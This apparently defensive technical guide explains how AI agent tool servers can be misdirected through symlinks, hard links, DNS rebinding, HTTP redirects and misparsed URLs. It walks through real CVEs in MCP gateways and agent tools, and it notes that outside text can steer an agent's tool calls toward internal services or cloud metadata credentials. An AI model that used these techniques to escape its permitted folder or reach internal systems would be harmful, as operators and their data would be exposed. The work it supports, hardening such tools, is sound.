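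The easiest options for a tool's developer depend on the programming language. Since version 1.24, Go has included `os.Root`, a type that lets a program open a root directory once and then request files by names relative to it. On Unix, Go opens path components with `openat` and `O_NOFOLLOW` and handles symlinks itself. It follows links that stay inside the root and returns an error for links that leave it.

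The `os.Root` documentation from Go (2024) lists several limits. `os.Root` rejects every absolute symlink, and it doesn't block mounts, device files or the special files in `/proc`. Go follows any symlinks in the root directory's path when a program opens it, so a server should open the directory before anyone untrusted can alter that path. On Unix, the functions that change a file's permissions, owner or timestamps by name have a small race that can make the change affect a link instead of its target.

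Python lets a program open files relative to a directory descriptor and pass `O_NOFOLLOW`, but *Safe Path Handling*, a guide from the security company Snyk, notes that Python's standard library has no counterpart to `os.Root`. A Python developer must write the walk by hand. For Rust, the guide points to cap-std, a library that gives a program access to files only through directories the program has already opened.

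Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, is the hardest case because it does not offer `openat`. Neil reports that even `os.Root` loses its protection against races in Go programs compiled to run on Node.js. The MCP reference filesystem server is a Node.js program, so closing its remaining race over parent directories would require a native add-on or a helper program in another language.

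### Writing safely

If a tool opens an existing file for writing with the common flag `O_TRUNC`, the kernel empties the file before the tool can check what it opened. In *Where Do You Want to Go Today?*, Chari, Halevi and Venema therefore open the file without that flag, check it, and then empty it through the descriptor. Go's convenience function for writing a file inside an `os.Root` uses `O_TRUNC`, so a tool that has further checks to make should open the file separately. Opening a file for reading may also wait forever if the name turns out to be a pipe that another program controls, unless the tool uses a non-blocking flag.

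A tool that replaces a whole file doesn't need to open the old one:

1. It opens the directory that will hold the file, using the walk or `openat2`, and keeps the descriptor.
2. It creates a temporary file with a random name relative to that descriptor. The flags `O_CREAT` and `O_EXCL` make this fail if the name already exists, even as a symlink.
3. It writes the new content and sets the file's permissions through the temporary file's own descriptor.
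4. It calls `renameat` to move the temporary file over the target name, giving both names relative to the directory descriptor.

The reference filesystem server uses full paths when it creates and renames its temporary file. If it used a directory descriptor instead, the kernel wouldn't look up the parent directories again, so replacing one with a symlink couldn't redirect the write. If someone moved the directory in the meantime, the new file would go into the same directory at its new location.

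Someone who can write to that directory could still replace the temporary file just before the rename. But they could also replace the finished report, so the race gives them no access to other folders.

Renaming has side effects when the target is a symlink or has more than one hard link. If `latest.csv` is a symlink, the rename replaces the link with an ordinary file and leaves the November report in `archive` unchanged. To update the report itself, the tool should follow the link with the walk and perform the rename in `archive`. If the target has a second hard link, the other name keeps the old content. This protects a payroll file that someone has linked into `reports`, but it also separates names that a user may have linked deliberately.

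### Hard links and mounts

Neither the walk nor `RESOLVE_BENEATH` detects a hard link such as `reports/summary.csv`, which is a second name for the salaries file, because resolving that name never takes the kernel outside the folder. After opening a file, the tool can check its link count and refuse the file if the count is above one.

Chari and colleagues point out that refusing to open every file with more than one hard link would let anyone who can create a hard link to a file make that file impossible to open. Hard links also have legitimate uses. Old Usenet software, for example, used them to store one article under several newsgroups.

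Checking the link count can also fail. Suppose someone hard-links the salaries file as `reports/summary.csv`, and the payroll program later replaces the original by renaming a new version into place. The old version now has only the name in `reports`, so its link count is one and the tool accepts it. Chari and colleagues describe a similar case in which an administrator deletes the original name. Keeping sensitive files on a different file system from the agent's folder is more reliable, because hard links cannot cross file systems.

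Mounts depend more on the operator than on the attacker. Neil says `os.Root` defends against things that ordinary users can create, such as symlinks, so it does not block mounts. This is reasonable if the operator knows what the container software has mounted under the agent's folder. If the operator is unsure, a tool on Linux can add `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`, which makes the kernel refuse to cross mount points. The agent's folder can itself be a mount, because the kernel refuses only crossings after the starting descriptor.

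### Which links to allow

A file tool that refused every symlink would be simpler, but it wouldn't work on many ordinary projects. The JavaScript package manager pnpm builds its dependency folder out of symlinks and often hard-links the package files from a shared store. npm, the standard package manager for Node.js, uses symlinks to connect packages kept in one repository. On Linux and macOS, a Python virtual environment usually contains a symlink to an interpreter elsewhere on the disk.

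*openat2(2)* also warns that a new operating system release may turn part of a system path into a symlink, which would break a program that refuses all links. The manual recommends making the restriction configurable unless it serves a specific security purpose. Confining an agent is such a purpose, but `RESOLVE_BENEATH` usually achieves it while blocking fewer legitimate links. It permits pnpm's links within a project and npm's links between packages in one repository, but still refuses the link to the Python interpreter.

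Chari and colleagues proposed a rule based on who could have created a link. A directory is unsafe for a user if anyone other than that user or the administrator can write to it. Once a path passes through an unsafe directory, their procedure refuses to follow any later symlink or `..`, or to open a file with several hard links. For example, another user might turn `/var/mail/root` into a link to the system's password file, so that an administrator's mail program would append to that file. The procedure refuses the link because other users can write to `/var/mail`.

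They tested the rule on Fedora, Ubuntu and FreeBSD by logging violations without blocking them. They found that most programs never broke it and concluded that it would have stopped all 177 symlink flaws listed in the US vulnerability database since January 2008. The main exception was a web site that several people maintained together, using shared folders and many symlinks. For such cases they described a looser variant, under which the web site would work. It follows links out of unsafe directories but refuses a file that also has a safe name. These tests are from about 2009, so they are weak evidence about today's package managers.

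A more serious limitation for agents is that the rule distinguishes only between user accounts. Chari and colleagues consider it virtually impossible on most Unix systems to protect processes running under the same account from each other. If the agent's commands and the file tool share an account, a folder that only this account can write to counts as safe, and the tool will follow any link the agent creates there. The rule is therefore useful only if the operator runs them under separate accounts. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` confines the path whether or not the accounts are separate.

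A reasonable default on Linux is therefore to follow relative links inside the permitted folder and refuse everything else. If a project needs a target outside the folder, such as the Python interpreter, the operator can list that target's directory as a second permitted root, perhaps for reading only. When a link leads to that directory, the tool starts a new confined lookup from the second root's descriptor. If a link points anywhere the operator has not listed, the tool should refuse to follow it and return an error that names the link, so that a user can tell a blocked escape from a missing file.

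## How can an approved hostname lead to a different machine?

To connect to a hostname, a program needs its network address, which it gets from the Domain Name System (DNS). When a tool server fetches `http://data.example.com/prices.csv`, it first queries a DNS resolver for the address of `data.example.com`. The tool server's operator, or the operator's cloud or internet provider, usually runs the resolver. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it queries the domain's authoritative server, which the domain's owner runs or rents. The answer is a record containing an address such as `203.0.113.7`.

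Each record has a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds for which a resolver may reuse it before querying again. The domain's owner can set a long TTL to reduce the number of queries, or a short one so that moving a website to another machine takes effect quickly.

Many gateways and tool servers try to protect internal machines by looking up the hostname in a URL and refusing the request if the address is internal. Otherwise, they pass the URL to an HTTP client, the library that makes the web request, which looks up the hostname again. The two lookups can give different addresses for harmless reasons. Large websites spread visitors over many machines, and the two lookups may use different resolvers or caches.

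A domain's owner can also deliberately make the hostname resolve to a public address for the validator and an internal one for the client, an attack called DNS rebinding. In the notation used for files, n stays the same, but the attacker decides what resolve(n, c, t) returns each time.

Rebinding takes less access than swapping a symlink, which requires write access to a folder on the tool server's disk. To rebind a hostname, an attacker needs only a domain name and a way to make the tool request it, which can be a link on a web page that the agent will read. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) notes that outside text can influence a model's tool calls and concludes that servers must treat all tool-call arguments as untrusted.

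### What an internal address gives access to

Some addresses work only inside one network. In IPv4, the older form of internet address, these private addresses are those that begin with 10, with 192.168, or with 172 followed by a number from 16 to 31. Companies use them for databases, administration pages and other services, some of which accept requests from any machine that can reach them. Addresses that begin with 127 are loopback addresses, which lead back to the machine making the request.

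A tool server inside a company's network can connect to machines at private addresses, such as `10.0.0.5`, that outsiders can't reach directly from the public internet. If the server fetches any URL it receives, an outsider can use it to reach those machines, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

On a cloud machine, the most valuable target is often the metadata service. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes the one on Amazon's virtual machines, which supplies temporary credentials so that developers don't have to store permanent ones in their programs. Only software on the machine can reach the service's address, `169.254.169.254`, but that includes a tool server running there. If the server returns the credentials to an attacker, the attacker can use whatever permissions the operator gave the machine.

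Amazon's newer version of the service, IMDSv2, requires a program to obtain a token with a PUT request and include it in later requests, according to AWS's *Use the Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata*. Operators should require IMDSv2 because a tool that sends only simple GET requests can't obtain the token. A tool that lets the caller choose the method and headers might still complete both steps, and IMDSv2 doesn't protect databases or administration pages elsewhere on the network.

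### Three flaws in IBM's ContextForge

IBM's ContextForge MCP Gateway connects agents to MCP servers, ordinary web services and other agents. In 2026 IBM fixed three rebinding flaws in it, each in a different part of the program that sends requests.

The flaw in ContextForge's gateway-test endpoint, which sends a trial request to a URL supplied by the caller, followed the pattern above. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3684* (2026), ContextForge looked up the hostname and rejected private, loopback and metadata addresses. It then gave the HTTP client the hostname instead of the checked address, so the client looked up the name again. The endpoint returned the response to the caller.

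ContextForge's developers had recorded this limitation in two code comments. In one, on the validation function, they described the attack and wrote that true mitigation "requires pinning the validated IP into the connection". In the other, at the call to that function, they gave a ticket number and suggested the same repair. ContextForge also had settings to block listed networks and to reject hostnames whose lookup failed, but both applied only to the validator's lookup.

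The flaw was hard to exploit. It required an operator to have turned on the administration interface, which is off by default, and the attacker needed an account with explicit permission to read gateway settings. Its severity score was 6.6 (medium). According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-53708*, the repaired version, 1.0.3, was released on 10 June 2026, and IBM's advisory is dated 15 June.

ContextForge 1.0.3 was still vulnerable when agents invoked tools. ContextForge lets users register a web service as a tool by giving its URL. IBM (2026) reported that the gateway checked this URL only at registration, then used the stored URL whenever someone invoked the tool. A user could register a hostname with a public address and change its DNS record to an internal address days later, so the record's TTL hardly mattered and the attack didn't require precise timing.

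This flaw, CVE-2026-18905, had a severity score of 7.7 (high), and an attacker needed only a low-privilege account to exploit it. IBM merged the fix on 29 July, included it in version 1.0.7, and published its bulletin on 2 September. For operators who could not upgrade, IBM suggested letting only fully trusted users create tools, but noted that this would not remove the flaw.

Repeating the check at each invocation would have shortened the gap between the check and the connection from days to a fraction of a second. But if the HTTP client then looked up the hostname again, tool invocation would have had the same flaw as the gateway-test endpoint. To close the gap, the software must check the address at each invocation and connect to that same address.

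The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-77822, was in the endpoint through which one agent calls another. In a bulletin also dated 2 September, IBM (2026) said that every other outbound path in the gateway now pinned the address at connection time, but this one did not. A low-privilege user could use rebinding to reach an internal service and receive its full response. IBM rated the flaw 8.2 (high) and fixed it in version 1.0.9.

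| Part of ContextForge | CVE | What was missing | CVSS 3.1 score | Privileges needed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway test | CVE-2026-53708 | Pinning of the checked address | 6.6 | High | 1.0.3 |
| Tool invocation | CVE-2026-18905 | Any check after registration | 7.7 | Low | 1.0.7 |
| Agent-to-agent calls | CVE-2026-77822 | The pinning that other paths had | 8.2 | Low | 1.0.9 |

The scores are a poor guide to which flaw is easiest to exploit. IBM rated the attack on agent-to-agent calls as more complex than the attack on tool invocation, which is reasonable because only the agent-to-agent attack involves a race. The agent-to-agent flaw still scored higher because IBM gave it a high impact on integrity, meaning the attacker's ability to change data, and gave the tool-invocation flaw none. IBM doesn't explain this difference in the bulletins. With no integrity impact, the agent-to-agent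 flaw would score 6.3 under the CVSS 3.1 formula.

IBM's developers already had working pinning code by the time they fixed agent-to-agent calls, but one path didn't use it. Another path had lacked even the basic check. stack.watch's *IBM Contextforge Mcp Gateway*, a page that collects CVE records, lists CVE-2026-8355, published in October 2026. When a user registered a gateway that logs in through OAuth, a standard for granting programs access to accounts, ContextForge checked the gateway's main URL but not the separate URL from which it requested login tokens. An attacker could enter an internal address there without rebinding.

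It is therefore safer to put the lookup, check and connection in one function that every outbound request must use. This should include connection tests, login requests and health checks as well as tool calls, since they also contact other machines. An automated test can reject new code that creates its own HTTP client. Operators should upgrade beyond 1.0.9, because stack.watch lists another SSRF flaw, published on 13 November, that affects versions up to 1.0.11.

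During OAuth login, an MCP client fetches several URLs that the MCP server supplies, so a malicious server can direct the client to an internal address. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that DNS rebinding can defeat a check on these URLs and recommends that developers consider pinning the DNS result.

### When the checked address is lost

The server mcp-atlassian connects agents to Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's tools for tracking work and sharing documents. A caller can specify the address of either service in a request header. After the discovery of CVE-2026-27826, an SSRF flaw in that feature, the developers added a function that looked up the hostname and checked that every IP address found was public.

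The function returned an error message if the check failed and nothing if it passed. It discarded the addresses it had looked up, so the code that later made the request had only the hostname and had to look it up again. OSV's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* (2026), published on 10 July, gives this incomplete repair a severity score of 6.5. An attacker needed no account to exploit the flaw, which version 0.22.0 fixed.

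The person who reported the flaw ran the real validation function with a simulated resolver that returned a public address first and the metadata address afterwards. The function approved the hostname, but the next lookup returned the forbidden metadata address. The reporter said this proved the structural flaw but was not a live attack on a running server, which would also require a hostile DNS server and winning the race between the check and the later lookup.

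Pinning requires a validation function that returns the approved addresses and a program that connects to one of them. A function that returns only yes or no can't support this, however thorough its check is. In FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers in Python, the validation function returns the URL with the addresses it found, and the fetch function uses those addresses to pin the connection.

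Tencent's WeKnora is a framework that uses language models to search and analyse documents. Its `web_fetch` tool checked a URL and then passed it unchanged to a headless browser (one with no visible window), which looked up the hostname again. GCVE's *GHSA-H6GW-8F77-MMMP* (2026) explains that a user could ask an agent with web search to fetch a page from a hostile domain and receive content from a service on WeKnora's own machine.

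Tencent fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-30858, in version 0.3.0, and GitHub published the advisory on 6 March 2026. The advisory rates the attack as needing no privileges, and its ratings produce a score of 7.5 under the CVSS 3.1 formula. OSV's *CVE-2026-30858* (2026) rates it as needing low privileges and gives 6.5, although its description also refers to an unauthenticated attacker. Both rate the attack as simple, but the reporter said it was not fully reliable and needed several attempts.

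### Connecting to the address that passed the check

A tool can close the gap by doing only one lookup and using its result for both the check and the connection:

1. Take the hostname from the URL and look it up once, collecting all the addresses that DNS returns.
2. Check every address, and refuse the request if any of them is not an ordinary public address.
3. Open the network connection to one of the checked addresses instead of to the hostname.
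4. Put the original hostname in the request's `Host` header, because one machine may serve many websites and needs to know which one the client wants.
5. For HTTPS, also use the original hostname when asking for and verifying the server's TLS certificate, which proves that the server may use that name.
6. Repeat the process from step 1 for each new connection, including a retry after a connection fails.

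An open connection is like the file descriptor in the previous section. Once the tool has connected, a change in DNS can't move the connection to another machine, so the tool can send several requests over it without another lookup.

Replacing the hostname in the URL with the address usually breaks HTTPS, because the client then checks the certificate against the address, and most certificates cover only names. Turning off the certificate check to make the request work would let anyone who can intercept the traffic impersonate the website. The advisories for ContextForge and mcp-atlassian instead suggest replacing the part of the HTTP client that looks up names or opens connections, so the rest of the client can keep using the original hostname.

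Another method lets the client look up the hostname itself but checks the chosen address immediately before the client connects. Go's standard networking library, for example, has a hook that receives the resolved address at this stage. This method is as safe as passing the address to the client, provided the client connects to the address the hook checked. Syed's draft also requires servers to check the resolved address when they connect, not when they parse the URL.

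The tool should not keep a pinned address indefinitely. A website may move, and its cloud provider may give the old address to another customer. If ContextForge had stored the address at a tool's registration and used it for months, it would have prevented rebinding but eventually contacted the wrong machine. OSV's entry for the gateway-test flaw also suggests limiting the time between validation and connection. This keeps the address current but can't replace pinning, because an attacker may change the record within any limit long enough to be practical.

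Whether pinning is enough depends on the policy. If the policy forbids internal machines, it is enough to check the address and connect to that same address. If an administrator approved `api.partner.example` because of the company that runs it, checking that the address is public proves little, since anyone can rent a public address. The certificate check is better evidence in that case, and it still works when the company moves to a new address.

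Certificate checks also make rebinding less useful. An internal service normally has no valid certificate for the attacker's hostname, so an HTTPS client ends the connection before sending the request. FastMCP's fetch function pins the address and accepts only HTTPS. HTTPS without pinning would be weaker because the client would still contact the internal machine, and the error or delay could reveal whether a service was running there.

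Developers need to test for rebinding specifically. Syed's scanner, mcp-safeguard, tests a server with a harmless request, a redirect to a restricted address and a direct request to the metadata service. A server that checks addresses but does not pin them could pass all three. The demonstration for mcp-atlassian is a better model for a test because it uses a resolver that changes its answer after the check. A developer can extend it to confirm that the program connects only to the approved address.

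### IPv6 and names with several addresses

A hostname can have both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, so a check that looks only at IPv4 may approve a name that the client then reaches over IPv6. Amazon's metadata service has the IPv4 address `169.254.169.254`, and AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* gives its IPv6 address as `fd00:ec2::254`. Blocking only the IPv4 address would leave the same credentials reachable on a machine where the IPv6 address is in use.

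The Model Context Protocol's guidance lists `fc00::/7` and `fe80::/10` as IPv6 ranges to block, along with the loopback address `::1`. The number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the range share. The guidance also advises developers not to write their own address parser, because an IPv4 address can appear inside an IPv6 address or in unusual number formats. A well-tested library can convert these forms before the check. FastMCP allows only public internet addresses, which is safer than listing forbidden ranges because any range the developer forgot is blocked by default.

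DNS may also return several addresses of the same kind. If the validator checks only one of them, the client may choose another. Many clients also try a second address when the first doesn't respond, and some try IPv4 and IPv6 almost at the same time. The tool can refuse any name with an internal address, or it can remove the internal addresses and give the client the rest. Refusing is simpler and more cautious, but it will block companies that publish public and private addresses under one name.

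### Proxies and browsers

Many companies send outbound web traffic through a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. The HTTP client often gives the proxy a hostname, and the proxy looks up the address itself. It doesn't use the result of any lookup the tool did earlier to check the name, so it may connect to a different machine. The developer may not notice, because many HTTP libraries automatically use the proxy listed in the machine's settings.

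In that arrangement the proxy has to check and pin the address. The Model Context Protocol's guidance mentions Smokescreen as an example of an outbound proxy that prevents SSRF. FastMCP has a separate mode for trusted proxies, in which it refuses the request if no configured proxy would carry it. Without that refusal, a mistake in the proxy settings could send the request directly to an address that neither FastMCP nor the proxy had checked.

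Browsers are harder to control because one page can cause dozens of connections. The browser looks up names for images, scripts and embedded pages, and scripts can make more requests after the page has loaded. Chrome has a launch option that maps a hostname to a fixed address, so a tool could pin the main page's hostname. But the page's requests to other hostnames would remain unchecked, and blocking them all would break many websites.

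A tool that needs a full browser should therefore send all the browser's traffic through a proxy that checks every destination, or run the browser on a network that can't reach internal machines. If the tool needs only the text of a simple page, an ordinary HTTP client with pinning is easier to secure. Syed points out that some browser tools have access to a user's browser profile, so a request to an internal website may also use that person's login.

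### Blocking internal addresses at the network

An outbound firewall rule can stop a connection that gets past the tool's own check. The rule applies to the address the machine is actually sending data to, regardless of the hostname or any earlier lookup. IBM recommends such rules for operators who can't yet upgrade ContextForge, and Syed recommends enforcing them in the operating system or container, independently of the tool's own check.

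Firewall rules on the machine or container itself can cover both loopback traffic and requests to the metadata service. A firewall elsewhere on the network can't block loopback traffic, which never leaves the machine, and Amazon's security groups, the usual firewall for its virtual machines, don't filter requests to the metadata service. Other software on the machine may need the metadata service, so it is better to restrict only the process that fetches URLs.

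Many companies run their tool servers on private addresses, so a gateway often has good reason to contact internal machines. The operator must then allow those addresses, and rebinding could still lead an unprotected fetch tool to them. The operator can avoid this by running the public fetch tool separately from the part that calls internal servers, so that the fetch tool needs no exceptions for internal addresses. Firewall rules are a useful second barrier, but they don't replace pinning.

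### When a web page uses rebinding to reach a local tool server

In the cases so far, rebinding misdirected requests from a gateway or tool server. An attacker can also use rebinding to send requests through a person's web browser to an MCP server on that person's computer.

Browsers normally prevent a script on one website from reading responses from another. Under this rule, called the same-origin policy, an origin is defined by the scheme (such as `http`), hostname and port, but not the network address. Suppose a user opens a page from `attacker.example`, and the attacker then changes that name's address to `127.0.0.1`. The browser still treats both addresses as one origin, so the page's script can send requests to a server on the user's computer and read the replies.

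The official Python toolkit for MCP was vulnerable to DNS rebinding (CVE-2025-66416). According to GCVE's *GHSA-9H52-P55H-VW2F* (2025), a server was exposed if it ran on the local machine, communicated over HTTP, required no authentication, and lacked the toolkit's optional rebinding protection. A malicious website could then call the server's tools on the user's behalf. Servers that use standard input and output (stdio) were not affected, because a web page can't connect to them.

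Red Hat's *CVE-2025-66416* rates the flaw 8.1 (high). The attacker needs no account, but the user has to take some action, such as visiting the malicious page. Since version 1.23.0, released with the advisory in December 2025, the toolkit has enabled protection by default for servers created with its standard `FastMCP()` function on `127.0.0.1` or `localhost`. Developers who assemble a server from lower-level parts must still configure the protection themselves.

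The same kind of flaw in a gateway can expose many servers at once. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025) describes one in Docker's MCP Gateway that could let a malicious page or advertisement use any tool behind the gateway. The default stdio mode was not vulnerable.

The repair is to check two headers that the browser adds to its requests:

- `Host` contains the hostname and port to which the browser believes it is connecting. After rebinding, it still contains `attacker.example`, so a server that accepts only `localhost` and `127.0.0.1` can reject the request.
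- `Origin` identifies the website whose page made the request. Browsers include it with the POST requests that MCP uses, and a script can't change it.

The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 HTTP specification requires servers to validate `Origin` and reject invalid values with status 403. It also recommends that local servers accept connections only from the same machine. This keeps out other computers on the network, but it can't stop rebinding by itself, because the user's browser is on the same machine. The protocol's Python toolkit checks both headers (Model Context Protocol, *transport_security*).

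A `Host` check can also help protect an internal service from the outbound attack. When rebinding misdirects a fetch tool, the request usually carries the attacker's hostname, so a service that accepts only its own name would reject it. An operator can't count on every internal service to check `Host`, so the fetch tool still needs pinning. Pinning can't protect a local MCP server from a web page, because the browser makes that connection. A local HTTP server that also fetches URLs needs header checks on the requests it receives and pinning on the requests it sends.

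## How can an approved URL lead somewhere else through redirects or misreading?

A tool server can connect to the machine the gateway approved and still fetch its data from another one, because a web server may answer a request with an HTTP redirect to a new URL. A redirect has a status code beginning with 3 and usually a `Location` header containing the new URL. Many HTTP clients fetch that URL automatically and give the calling program only the final response.

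Suppose a policy lets an agent fetch anything from `data.example.com`, and the agent asks for a price list:

1. The gateway reads `https://data.example.com/prices.csv`, finds the hostname on its list and approves the call.
2. The tool server looks up the hostname, confirms that the address is public and connects to it.
3. The machine at that address sends the redirect below.
4. The tool server's HTTP client requests the new URL from `10.0.0.5`, a machine inside the company's network, and the tool returns the reply to the agent.

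```
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: http://10.0.0.5/export
```

The gateway approved one URL, but the tool server followed a redirect and fetched a second one as well. The redirect may have been in place for years, so an attacker doesn't have to change anything between the approval and the fetch.

A redirect works much like a symlink, but it is stored on someone else's machine, so the gateway can't read it without sending a request. Even if the gateway sends a trial request first, the site can respond differently to the tool server a moment later. If the call places an order, the trial request would also place one.

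The attacker doesn't need to control the approved site either. Many websites have a page, known as an open redirect, that forwards visitors to whatever address the link contains, for example after a login. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives redirects as one reason a list of trusted sites is not enough. If the check covers only the first domain, an attacker can sometimes route a request through a trusted site to a hostile one.

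### What the client sends to the new URL

The status code affects whether the client repeats the original request or sends a simpler one, which matters most for POST requests because they carry data in a body. *3xx Redirection* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), part of the HTTP standard, lists 301, 302, 307 and 308 as codes that point to another location for the same resource. Code 303 instead sends the client to a page about the result, such as a receipt.

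| Code | Name | What usually happens to a POST | What happens to its body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | Moved Permanently | Becomes GET | The client drops it |
| 302 | Found | Becomes GET | The client drops it |
| 303 | See Other | Becomes GET | The client drops it |
| 307 | Temporary Redirect | Stays POST | The client sends it again |
| 308 | Permanent Redirect | Stays POST | The client sends it again |

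The first two rows describe what clients usually do more than what the standard requires. According to http.dev's *HTTP Redirections*, clients may change POST to GET after a 301, and most browsers do. The early HTTP specification was unclear about this for 302, which is why 303 and 307 exist. The current text for 308 lacks the explicit ban on changing the method that appears under 307, according to an entry in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, the list of reported corrections to internet standards. Developers should therefore test what their own HTTP client does.

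The differences between redirect status codes matter little for a tool that only reads pages but a great deal for one that submits data. If an agent posts a customer record to an approved partner and the partner's server responds with a 307 or 308, a client that follows redirects sends the whole record to the new host. After a 301 or 302, the client usually does not forward the record but fetches an ordinary page instead, which a poorly written tool may report as a successful submission.

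Credentials often travel in headers, and HTTP libraries protect only certain header names. The standard library that Docker's *Fetch Tool* uses removes a few well-known headers, including `Authorization` and `Cookie`, when a redirect leads to another domain, but it would pass on a key that an operator had configured under another name. Docker's tool therefore removes every operator-configured header whenever the host changes. The tool supports only GET, so it can't send request bodies. In a tool that can, removing headers wouldn't protect a password in a POST body, which would still reach the new host after a 307 or 308 redirect.

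### Tools that checked only the first URL

The `fetch_url` tool in DeepSeek TUI, a terminal agent, looked up the hostname in a URL and checked the resulting address against a list of restricted ones, but a redirect could then send the request to an internal service. OSV's *GHSA-96ff-gc8g-wpvg* (2026), published on 14 May, gives this flaw (CVE-2026-45310) a severity score of 7.4 (high). An attacker needed no account, but a user had to take some action.

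Open WebUI, a web interface for language models, had the same flaw in several places. Corgea's *Open WebUI has a SSRF Bypass via HTTP Redirect Following* explains that the validation function checked only the URL the caller submitted, while three HTTP libraries used later followed redirects by default. An earlier fix, for CVE-2025-65958, did not prevent this bypass.

A fix in the agent framework PraisonAI was also incomplete. Its `web_crawl` function blocked direct requests to internal addresses, but its fallback HTTP client followed redirects automatically without checking where they led. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55523* notes that the function returned the body of the redirected response, so an attacker who could influence the URL might read an internal service's reply.

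In two of these three projects, developers had already fixed the address check once without looking at what the HTTP client did after the check. A reviewer can find this mistake quickly by searching the code for the client's redirect setting, which is on by default in some libraries and off in others.

### Refuse, follow, check or ask again

The simplest policy is to refuse all redirects. This suits calls to a fixed API, where a redirect is unusual and may indicate a fault. It works badly for general browsing, because websites use redirects to send visitors from HTTP to HTTPS or from an old address to a new one. Some also keep files on a separate domain. Docker's sample list of permitted hosts, for example, includes subdomains of `githubusercontent.com` as well as `github.com`.

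A looser policy follows redirects only within the same host. *WebFetch*, the page-reading tool in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, does this automatically, according to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), which is based on an inspection of the running program. According to Mintlify's *Web search*, if the redirect leads to a different host, the tool returns the new URL in a message and Claude makes a new request. Claude Code asks for permission by hostname, so a redirect within one host stays within what the user approved.

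Checking only that a redirect stays on the same host is too weak for some policies. The redirect can keep the hostname but change the port, which may lead to a different service, or switch from HTTPS to HTTP, which removes the certificate check. It can also lead outside the one folder of a website that an administrator meant to allow.

The third policy follows redirects to other hosts but checks each hop. To do this, a tool turns off automatic redirects in its HTTP client and handles them itself:

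1. Read the new URL from the `Location` header. If it is relative, combine it with the URL that produced the redirect.
2. Apply the whole policy to the result, as if the agent had just asked for it, and pin the address again.
3. Remove credentials unless the operator meant them for the new host, and refuse to resend a body there without a fresh approval.
4. Send the request. If another redirect comes back, start again, up to a fixed limit.

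Pydantic AI, a Python framework for agents, began checking every hop as part of a fix for request forgery. It follows at most ten redirects, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2980*. The reference fetch server for MCP also checks every hop. By default it refuses any request whose hostname has even one non-public address, and it applies each new host's `robots.txt`, the file that lists what automated visitors should avoid. *Fetch MCP Server* warns that the address check doesn't stop DNS rebinding. Docker's tool blocks rebinding on connections it makes directly, and it compares every redirect target with the operator's list of domains.

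Glama still reproduces a fetch server, apparently derived from an earlier version of the reference server, that simply sets its HTTP client to follow redirects. An operator therefore can't assume that a server called "fetch" has the current protections.

When a separate gateway holds the policy, a tool server that checks every redirect against its own rules may still follow one the gateway would have refused, because it has no copy of the gateway's rules. The tool server can solve this by returning the new URL to the agent instead of following the redirect. The agent then makes another tool call, and the gateway checks the second URL as it did the first.

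This fourth policy requires an extra model step for each hop. It also shows the model a URL written by an outside website, and the model may treat any instructions hidden in it as genuine. If a person has to approve every new host, the prompts can become routine. OpenAI similarly says that frequent warnings from strict site lists can train people to click through without thinking.

Claude Code follows redirects within one host and returns the others as new calls, which is a sensible default for reading web pages behind a separate gateway. A tool that has its own complete copy of the policy can instead check each hop itself, which saves the model a step. Requests that change something should stop at the first redirect, because the convenience seldom justifies resending an order or a payment to an address nobody has approved. These rules are not enough for a browser tool, because a page's HTML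 or scripts can also send the browser elsewhere without a redirect status code.

### When the check misreads the hostname

Even without a redirect, a check can approve a URL because it has misread which host the URL names. In its general form, a web URL looks like this:

```
https://user@host:port/path?query
```

The URL `https://docs.python.org@example.com/` leads to `example.com`. Here `docs.python.org` is a username, because the part before the `@` is the user-information field, an old way of supplying a username and sometimes a password. Someone skimming an approval prompt could easily miss this, and so could a program that compares only the start of the URL.

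Claude Code had a related flaw, CVE-2026-24052. Its *WebFetch* tool could load pages from a list of trusted domains without asking, and Claude Code checked domains against that list with `startsWith()`, which tests whether one piece of text begins with another. According to OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), `modelcontextprotocol.io` was on the list, so `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com` would also pass. The owner of `example.com` controls every name that ends in `.example.com`, so an attacker could have registered a domain, added the trusted name at the front and received automatic requests that might carry a user's data.

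Anthropic's filesystem server made the same mistake with folder names. Hostnames, unlike paths, need to be compared from the right, because the part that determines ownership is at the end. A subdomain match also has to include the dot before the domain. Docker's rule for `example.com` accepts `docs.example.com` but rejects `badexample.com`.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111, and the advisory appeared on 3 February 2026 with a score of 7.1. *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), lists it under "URL Redirection to Untrusted Site", a category GitHub assigned. However, the first and only request goes to the wrong host, without any redirect. Checking the host at every hop would therefore not have helped if the check had used the same comparison.

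### When two programs read different hosts

In other flaws, the check and the HTTP client interpret the same URL differently, though each interpretation is reasonable on its own. For instance, browsers treat a backslash in a web address as a forward slash, while some other parsers treat it as an ordinary character. If a backslash comes before an `@`, one program may treat the text on the left as the host, while another treats the text on the right as the host.

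IP addresses can also be misread, because the same address can be written in several ways. Many programs accept `167772165` for `10.0.0.5`, since it is the same 32-bit value written as a single decimal number. Hexadecimal and octal forms also exist. A blocklist that compares text will miss any form it doesn't list.

An IPv6 address in a URL has square brackets around it, as in `[2001:db8::7]`. The guard in mcp-fetch, an MCP server, treated the brackets as part of a hostname and tried to look up the whole string. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-80347*, the lookup found no addresses, so the guard reported the target as safe. The HTTP client then removed the brackets and connected. The flaw has a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.7. The attack required the guard both to misread the brackets and to treat a failed lookup as harmless, so refusing any host the guard couldn't resolve would have stopped it.

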